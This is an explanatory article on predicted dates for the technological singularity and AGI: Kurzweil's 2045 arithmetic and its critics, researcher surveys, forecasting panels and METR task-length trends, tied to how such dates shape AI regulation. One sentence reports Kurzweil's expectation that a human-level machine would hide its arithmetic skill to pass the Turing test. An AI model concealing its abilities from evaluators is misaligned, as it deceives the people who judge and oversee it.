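# Predicted dates for the singularity and their influence on AI regulation

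## What a predicted date for the singularity claims

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee human affairs beyond it. Authors define it differently, and many predict a year for it. The best-known prediction is 2045, made by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Researchers and the heads of AI companies also name years, often for a different event, such as machines matching people at most kinds of work. These dates matter for regulation because laws take years to write and bring into force. A parliament that expects superhuman machines within five years has reason to write different rules from one that expects them in fifty years, or never.

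In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value; for example, 1/x has no value at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. The earliest known use of the word for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites a 1958 tribute in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, and other people added the idea of superhuman machines.

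### Three versions of the singularity

The oldest version of the singularity involving a machine is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

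Good's argument describes a loop but doesn't specify how fast it runs. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three such loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. Anyone who predicts a date for an intelligence explosion is therefore also guessing which of these loops must be complete before runaway progress begins.

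The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge emphasized unpredictability. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". AI was only one of his four routes to that point. In the other three, large computer networks might "wake up", people might work so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected the technical means to create such intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.

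*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the singularity as a future period, rather than a point in time, in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In Kurzweil's version, people keep up with the machines by merging their own thinking with them. He predicted that by the end of the twenty-first century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind. He considers the resulting civilisation human even where it is no longer biological.

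Writers often blend these accounts, which hides a conflict between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), observed that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. If technology follows smooth curves, a forecaster can date its milestones fairly precisely. If nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, the curves are useless once such a mind exists. And if machines improve themselves at the speed of transistors, progress should outpace the old curve.

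This is a difficulty for the 2045 date in particular, because Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029. If Vinge's and Good's strong claims are right, earlier trends can't be used to predict dates in the sixteen years between. Kurzweil gives a partial answer when he says that seeing past the singularity is difficult but not impossible, because people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what lies beyond it. That may be true of broad outlines, but it is harder to accept for a specific year.

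Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and noted that some critics want to drop the term altogether. He also complained that many people take the word literally, assume that it means infinite growth, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The mathematics is worth a moment here, because it settles whether a growth curve can supply a date at all. Suppose that knowledge X grows according to

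$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}$$

where g is a constant. When φ = 1, growth is exponential, and X is finite in every year however far ahead one looks. When φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite future date, which anyone can work out from today's values. With φ = 2 and knowledge now growing at 2 per cent a year, for example, the curve goes vertical in 1/0.02 = 50 years. Sandberg did not expect a real infinity. On his reading, a result like that points to some abrupt change of regime near the date, or to a limit that the model leaves out.

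Kurzweil's curves, however, are exponential, or exponential with a rising exponent. Both kinds stay finite, so his equations do not single out a year. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he says that "singularity" is a metaphor and that he does not predict infinite rates of change. His date is the year he expects computing power to reach a level he judged large enough to count as a profound transformation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a review of his reasoning, found it unclear why any particular event should happen at that level, or why the smaller changes he expects in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough.

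### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Most arguments about dates use other terms alongside "singularity", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. AGI has no agreed test, so every forecast of it needs to state its own.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. This is a stricter standard than AGI. "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing as well as desk work. A program that translated as well as a professional translator, at ten times the price, would be a step towards AGI but would not meet the HLMI standard.

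Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early description of much the same thing. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form that thinks in ways people cannot. He doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach even one human insight after a thousand years' worth of thought.

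These levels need not arrive in order of difficulty. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2030, superintelligence in 2033 and HLMI in 2045 without contradicting herself, if she thinks cheap robots will take longer to develop than superintelligent software.

### One forecaster, two dates

Kurzweil gives separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity. In remarks reproduced in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he predicts that an AI will pass a valid Turing test in 2029 and so reach human-level intelligence. In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicts that the singularity, when people multiply their own effective intelligence, will come in 2045.

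Others describe the earlier date less carefully. MIT Libraries (2011), summarising the 2005 book, tied 2029 to reverse engineering the human brain, a neuroscience achievement that could happen without any machine passing for a person. The publisher's cover text for *The Singularity is Nearer* says AI will "exceed" human intelligence by the end of the decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and connect directly to human brains by 2045. A reader who remembers only that Kurzweil predicted "the singularity" could take the word to mean any of these events.

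Comparing forecasters' dates for the singularity can mislead because the dates may refer to different events. Vinge was dating the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil dates the singularity to around 2045, but the closest match in his forecast to Vinge's event is a machine passing the Turing test in 2029. He argues that such a machine will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and will have to hide its ability at arithmetic to avoid detection. The two men therefore nearly agree on when superhuman intelligence will arrive, even though their dates for the singularity are at least fifteen years apart.

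### What a complete forecast contains

A forecast that people can later check has five parts: an event, a test of whether it has happened, a probability, a year, and the conditions under which the forecast holds. People in the field use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive.

Even old predictions can specify an event, a rough probability and a deadline. In a passage that Vinge quotes, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a deadline that has now passed. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the previous thirty years. "Surprised" is a vague way to state a probability, but the fixed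 years keep the predicted date from moving later as time passes.

The test is usually the hardest part to supply. Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 without saying how to run it. When Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, the two had to write rules, which KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes part of the procedure, in which each session has at least three trials and the judges vote in each trial after a set of interviews.

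The bet's careful written rules proved useful in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed what its promoters called a Turing test. Without those rules, Kurzweil could have claimed to have won his $20,000 bet fifteen years early. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he was unimpressed, posted a transcript, and predicted a long period of such dubious claims.

Crowd forecasts show how much the choice of test matters. In an undated copy of *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters give an 85 per cent chance that an AI will pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030. The same page lists a 12 per cent chance that, by the same deadline, an AI will follow an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Some people would accept either feat as a sign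 of human-level AI, so a headline about "human-level AI before 2030" could cite either number.

People can easily leave out a forecast's probabilities and conditions when they quote it. The quoted year is often a median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 per cent chance of happening. Two forecasters with a median of 2045 may disagree sharply about the chance of a singularity by 2030, and that chance may be more useful than the median to a lawmaker drafting a rule now. If a forecast is conditional, such as 2045 "assuming that it happens this century", the forecaster has not said how likely the condition is.

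With all this in hand, "the singularity will come by 2045" can be written out in full. Using Kurzweil's meaning of the word, it becomes something like this:

> If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, engineers learn to connect human brains to outside computers, and societies cope with the ethical and political strain, then with probability *p*, by 31 December 2045 people with such connections will have a million times the intellectual capacity of an unaided person, as measured by test *T*.

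The slogan has no value for *p*. Kurzweil himself writes that long-term trends "suggest" the event "around 2045", which is less certain than "will" and less exact than "by". The slogan also has no *T*, and it is hard to think of a test that could distinguish a thousandfold increase in intellect from a millionfold one. It is also unclear how many people need to have the connection, which matters because connecting one volunteer in a laboratory and connecting half of humanity would be very different events for a health ministry.

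Kurzweil's promise that life will be transformed for the better by 2045 depends on meeting scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and he adds that failure would put human survival in question. His forecast therefore depends partly on public policy. Vinge, by contrast, argued that if the singularity is possible, it will happen even if every government fears it, because automation gives such a strong competitive advantage that a country forbidding it merely lets someone else get there first. A legislator's vote might therefore change Kurzweil's date but, according to Vinge, could not change his.

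### Agendas, frames and kinds of rule

Legislatures can deal with only a few problems at a time, and agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get lawmakers' attention and others do not. Severity is only one factor, since many severe problems wait for decades. A date can move a problem up the agenda by giving an open-ended worry a deadline, but a distant date can equally be a reason to wait. Kurzweil emphasizes nearness to general readers when he points out that babies born as he wrote would be graduating from college at the singularity. Whether such dates influence legislatures is a separate, empirical question.

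Framing means presenting a problem so that certain causes, harms and remedies stand out. The main writers on the singularity framed a similar prospect in very different ways. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which made delay the danger. Vinge wrote of possible extinction and looked for ways to shape how the change begins. Kurzweil expects AI to become an extension of people rather than a competitor, which makes access to the technology a natural concern. Someone who accepted the same year from all three would still get different ideas about what a government should do.

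A government's options also depend on the kind of rule. Voluntary principles state shared values, such as fairness or human control, and governments or international bodies adopt them without penalties for breach. They are quick to agree on and can mention a far-off prospect without defining it. Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, creates duties that regulators and courts enforce. Its drafters need a defined event and a test for it, much like those in a complete forecast, because a court has to decide whether a given system falls under the rule.

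Specialist bodies write technical standards, which are detailed specifications of, for example, how to test a system or document its training data. Following a standard is usually optional until a law or contract requires it. Company commitments are promises that AI developers make about their own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Commitments let a company act on a forecast much faster than a parliament can, but the company can also abandon them unless a law or contract makes them binding.

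## How Kurzweil calculates 2045

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by extending the trend of falling computing prices. He estimates how much computation a human brain performs and multiplies it by the number of people. He then looks for the year when the world's newly built computers will perform a billion times that total. The arithmetic fills only a few pages of *The Singularity Is Near*.

### From one brain to a billion times humanity

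Kurzweil measures computation in calculations per second (cps). The brain's capacity can't be measured directly, so he scales up from small parts of the nervous system whose functions researchers have reproduced in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the image processing in 0.02 grams of retina takes about a billion instructions per second. A brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ cps. Scaling up from a program that locates sounds as well as people do also gives 10¹⁴, and scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum gives 10¹⁵. Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thinks copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹, because the simulation would have to follow the behaviour of individual neurons.

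The rest is multiplication:

1. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each make 10²⁶ cps for the whole of humanity.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps.
3. The world will by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion lots of $1,000.
4. Each year's new computers will therefore add 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the human total.

On the same figures, the computers made in a single year will have as much computing power as all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil doesn't explain why he waits for a billion times as much rather than a million, which would take ten fewer doublings. AI Impacts noticed another oddity in his method, which compares one year's output of computers with all living brains. This makes little difference to the date if computers last only a few years.

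The 2029 forecast requires only enough computing to match one human brain. In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much, 10¹⁶ cps, by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialised chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet. He allowed about another decade for the software, which brought him to the end of the 2020s.

He justified the allowance by citing progress in brain research. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he says scientists will have finished reverse engineering the brain by 2029. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year. As AI Impacts pointed out, he never uses that growth to calculate how many years it will take for the software to be ready.

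### A formula for the date

If computing power per dollar doubles at a steady rate, the date follows from one line:

$$\text{date} = \text{start year} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{computation required}}{\text{computation available now}}\right)$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. In 2005 a personal computer ran at about 10⁹ cps. At one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain (10¹⁶ cps) after 23 doublings, in 2028, and that of all human brains (10²⁶ cps) after 56, in 2061.

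That is sixteen years later than Kurzweil's date. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, computing power per dollar has to double every eight and a half months on average. Kurzweil arrives at this rate by assuming that the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it did in his historical data, from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two in the middle and one by the early 2000s.

The book's appendix explains why the shrinking might continue. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers help people acquire knowledge, so W grows in proportion to itself. That alone gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds that the resources going into computing also grow exponentially, at some rate c:

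$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k\,e^{ct}\,W \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = W_0 \exp\left(\frac{k}{c}\,e^{ct}\right)$$

Here k and W₀ are constants, and the result is an exponential inside an exponential. The gap between 2061 and 2045 therefore depends on the money and effort put into computing growing exponentially for four decades, and the equation has no term for discoveries getting harder to make. Even with that growth, the curve in the appendix doesn't reach 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 until 2049, later than the mid-2040s date in the main text.

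Kurzweil argues that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. As a test of that claim, the table shows the delay that results from raising the computation required.

| Computation required rises by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay if doubling takes 1 year | Delay if doubling takes 2.5 years | Delay according to Kurzweil |
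|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 25 years | 8 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 years | 50 years | 15 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 30 years | 75 years | 21 years |

The delays Kurzweil calculates are short because he assumes that the doubling time will keep falling. With a constant doubling time of 2.5 years, a thousandfold error would move 2045 to 2070. His two figures for the brain, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹, differ by that much. His claim that the estimate can be rough holds only if he is right about the speed of the trend.

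### The curve after 2005

On the appendix curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps in 2023. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, compared this with data Kurzweil published in 2024. The best machine of 2023 delivered about 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000, a hundredth of the predicted figure. Even if computing power per dollar has doubled every year since, $1,000 buys about 8 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2026, less than a tenth of what he expected for 2023.

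Kurzweil's prediction was further off than the 2025 date suggests, because the 2023 machine, a Google TPU v5e, is a chip specialised for AI. He calculated in 2005 that specialised chips would bring that date forward by about eight years, so $1,000 should have bought the computing power of a brain by 2017.

In Kurzweil's favour, going from 10⁹ cps in 2005 to 10¹⁴ in 2023 takes almost 17 doublings in 18 years. That is close to one a year, which is impressive for a trend that many people expected to stall, but the further acceleration didn't happen. The comparison also slightly overstates the trend, since it starts with a home computer and ends with a specialised chip. Over a longer period the pace is slower. In a talk excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he puts the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half.

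Restarting the formula from 10¹⁴ cps in 2023 leaves 40 doublings before $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps. That would happen in 2063 if each doubling takes one year, in 2083 if it takes a year and a half, and in about 2123 if it takes 2.5 years. Letters from Prometheus is even more pessimistic and gives 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ cps as the likely level for 2045. That would mean a doubling time of more than three years, much longer than it has been so far, and the essay doesn't explain why progress should slow so sharply.

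Higher spending could make up part of the shortfall, because the 2045 threshold depends on how much computing the world builds as well as on its price. The same essay cites estimates by the researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years, and 130-fold over the seven after that. Extending that acceleration leads to about 10³⁵ cps by the mid-2040s. But this means projecting a 21-year trend forward for almost twice as long, and the essay expresses doubt that this makes sense. Higher spending would also help little on this scale, because a tenfold increase replaces only about three doublings.

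### Software and the complexity brake

Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that a fast computer isn't intelligent without a suitable program, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI systems are evolving faster than exponentially"), object that Kurzweil's calculation still leaves programs out. Kurzweil treats a denser chip as one that runs the same program faster, but it also has room for a larger program. They argue that a program N times larger can handle more than N times as much information. On graphics processors, which do much of their work locally, speed and program complexity can increase together.

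Unlike most critics of the calculation, they conclude that Kurzweil's growth rate is too low. They contrast their "exponential of the exponential" with his plain exponential, which isn't quite fair because his appendix already contains a double exponential. Even if there is room for a larger program, somebody still has to write or train it, and their argument gives no date for that.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought that software would delay the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down,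 an effect they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as knowledge grows. In terms of the formula, the computation required keeps rising while the computation available keeps doubling.

Kurzweil's answer starts from the genome, because the brain's initial design has to fit into human DNA. He estimates that the DNA's unique information compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up in 2005. An adult brain contains about a billion times more information, but a lot of it is repetition. For instance, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. He also recalls that critics of the Human Genome Project in 1990 thought it would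 take thousands of years at the speeds then possible, but the project finished early, in 2003.

This shows that the instructions for building a brain are short, but not that anyone can work out from them how the brain thinks. Kurzweil's own book gives a reason for doubt when it discusses simple computer rules whose patterns nobody can predict without running them. The genome project is also a weak comparison, because faster machines directly speed up the measuring involved in reading DNA, but not the work of explaining a brain.

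Engineers have since made most of their progress by the third route Allen and Greaves listed. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain. That makes the complexity brake a poor argument against human-level AI in general, but it also weakens Kurzweil's explanation of why the software would be ready by 2029. The brake remains a serious objection to the 2045 date, because Kurzweil's singularity involves joining brains to machines, and it is hard to see how to do that well without much better neuroscience.

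Kurzweil, like Good, expects machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles once they reach human level. In a related objection, the writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argues that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. Naam calculates that if the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

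That figure looks too harsh. In this example, a team with an ability of 1 has already built a mind of 2. In the same time, a mind of 2 can do twice the work, which under the square rule is enough to build a mind of about 2.8. The next generations reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4. The machines improve themselves, but there is no explosion. If difficulty were proportional to intelligence instead, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last, and Kurzweil's cycle would produce the runaway growth he describes. Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth. The 2045 calculation does not depend on the answer, because it extrapolates hardware and does not use the redesign cycle.

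### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argued that cheap computing can make growth explode only if it easily replaces other goods and other kinds of work. If people still need things computing does not supply, such as houses and nurses, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and slow-growing industries limit growth in the whole economy. In an economy approaching a singularity, computing's share should instead climb, more of national income should go to the owners of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found some of these signs in American data, including a rising share of income for capital, but productivity growth was not accelerating, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

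The productivity figures in Letters from Prometheus support his view. American productivity grew by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984, but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. Kurzweil's own evidence from 2005 is more encouraging, but the growth it shows is slow. He reported that information technology's share of American output rose from 4.2 per cent in 1977 to 8.2 per cent in 1998, and gave it a doubling time of 23 years. At that rate, the share would reach about a third in 2045. Information technology would then be a very large industry, but the economy would still be recognisable.

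The natural reply to Nordhaus's tests is that they came too early. On Kurzweil's 2005 curve, the computers built in 2023 would have had at most a tenth of humanity's combined brainpower, so he too should have expected a sluggish economy in 2019. The kind of technology may also matter, since AI can save labour. Letters from Prometheus quotes the economist Robert Gordon, who observed in 2012 that recent inventions had mostly been devices for entertainment and communication rather than labour-saving machines. The essay cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise productivity by 16 to 33 per cent over one or two decades, and a McKinsey estimate of growth as high as 3.5 to 4 per cent a year. Even growth of 4 per cent a year would take about eighteen years to double output per worker, while Kurzweil's curve requires computing power to double in months. Nordhaus's tests are more useful for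 giving warning of a singularity over the coming decade than for refuting the 2045 date.

### What Kurzweil changed in 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps both dates and still bases them mainly on the falling price of computation. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that Kurzweil, in an interview about the book, stood by his 2005 predictions and gave 2029 as the date for both human-level intelligence and AGI. He has also said that the 2029 prediction dates from 1999.

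Letters from Prometheus notes that Kurzweil's new book makes no quantified forecast of future computing power per dollar, and connects this with the shortfall in 2023. Kurzweil now bases the 2045 date on a link between brain and computer with between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels, instead of on a level of computing power.

The predicted gain in intelligence has also shrunk. Kurzweil put it at "a billion fold" in remarks reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, but the publisher's text for his 2024 book describes a millionfold gain. A target a thousand times lower is ten doublings closer, so with a one-year doubling time the formula would give a date ten years earlier. The slower hardware, short by a factor of a hundred, would move the date back by nearly seven doublings. A new calculation would be unlikely to give 2045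 again, and the 2024 book doesn't include one.

Kurzweil gives no probability for 2045 in either book. His formula produces a single year however uncertain its inputs are, and his own estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ cps. Across that range, if the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 1 to 2.5 years from 2023, it could first match one brain in any year from 2023 to the mid-2060s. To say how likely each of those years is, a forecaster would have to judge how likely each input is, and then do the same for the software, which has no price curve to extend. Kurzweil does neither, so his method gives the year in which computing crosses a threshold he chose, without estimating the chance that the singularity will have happened by then.

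## How the dates that governments now hear are produced

Governments in 2026 hear forecasts from surveys of AI researchers, panels and websites that collect predictions, models that extend recent trends, and the heads of AI companies. Most of these forecasts, unlike Kurzweil's, state a probability, though company heads seldom give one. The dates run from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the organisers worded the question and whom they asked.

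### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put nearly the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

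The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive if nothing seriously disrupts science. Some respondents get a set of probabilities and name a year for each, while others get a set of years and give a probability for each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) turned each person's answers into a curve and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

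That date was 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, then 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Most of the change in the date came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the researchers may have been reacting to a product as much as to results in their own field.

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, and the dates researchers give are far later than those for every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Its 50 per cent date was 2047 for "all tasks" and 2116 for "all occupations". DailyAI reported the two dates side by side. In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap from 69 years to 56.

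The date for occupations is later than the date for tasks, but it should be the same or earlier. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. If a machine can diagnose, cut, stitch and reassure the family for less money than a surgeon, it can do the surgeon's whole job.

The researchers don't know why the gap is so large, but they suspect that the definitions and question formats contribute. The word "occupation" may make people picture particular jobs and the obstacles to replacing the people who do them, while "every task" stays abstract. Officials can accurately cite either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey, depending on whether they want to act soon or wait.

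Survey dates also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on, so its sample probably includes too few of their staff, and this would push the dates too late.

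There is some evidence that staff at the leading AI companies are less sceptical about explosive growth than academics are. It comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. That is too few interviews to estimate how many years this difference would add to or take off a survey's date.

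A newer poll gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. It reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expects AGI between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52.4 per cent also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, the timing of which is hard to predict.

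The date differs from 2042 partly because almost two years had passed and partly because the sample is small. The event is also easier to achieve. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and the definition doesn't require the system to be cheap or to do physical work such as plumbing.

### Panels and forecasting sites

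The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events of all kinds. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that included questions about AGI.

FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the same post describes a higher standard, the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

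The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expect that agreement if it happens. This wording avoids the need for a judge, but each answer combines a forecast of when the system will exist with a forecast of when most of the panel will accept that it does. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2045.

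The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread this as a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. To get the actual chance, multiply by the probability that AGI arrives before 2100 at all:

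$$P(\text{AGI by 2050}) \approx 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The same multiplication gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance is 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the median in 2057 or 2058. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early, based on the experts' own numbers.

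The 40 per cent is an approximation, because it multiplies the medians of two separate lists of answers. Consider three imaginary panelists:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Actual chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The medians in the first two columns match FRI's, but the median of the last column is 16 per cent, not 40. The shortcut works exactly when the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest, because the middle person is then the same in both columns. That seems a reasonable guess about real forecasters, but checking it would require their individual answers.

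FRI's experts give a later date than the AI Impacts survey, even though their definition of AGI is easier to meet, since it doesn't require physical work and allows the AI to cost more than human labour. Differences in who was asked and in the form of the question evidently affected the date more than the easier definition did. The experts may also be too cautious, since by May one model had nearly reached the level they forecast for December 2026 on a software benchmark.

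Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later, and the site combines the entries into a running figure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and the betting site Manifold that gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. That is more than 25 years earlier than the unconditional date from FRI's experts.

Forecasters on these sites are volunteers, and people who spend their free time predicting AI may well expect a lot from it. Combining several questions also makes it less clear what event is being predicted, because each question has its own test for whether the event has happened.

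### From task lengths to a date

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, tests how long a task an AI model can complete. It measures how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to the model. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50 per cent time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

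| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from the first row to the last, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. To turn this into a date, a forecaster chooses a horizon that would count as the milestone and applies the same formula as for Kurzweil's computers. If the milestone is a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours, it is 3.8 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. At 4.7 months each, those doublings would take until about August 2027.

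This estimate is less precise than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The formula gives early 2028 if it starts from 5 hours and August 2026 if it starts from 66.

The required success rate matters about as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. That gap is more than three doublings, so requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 adds 16 months to the date at the same rate of growth.

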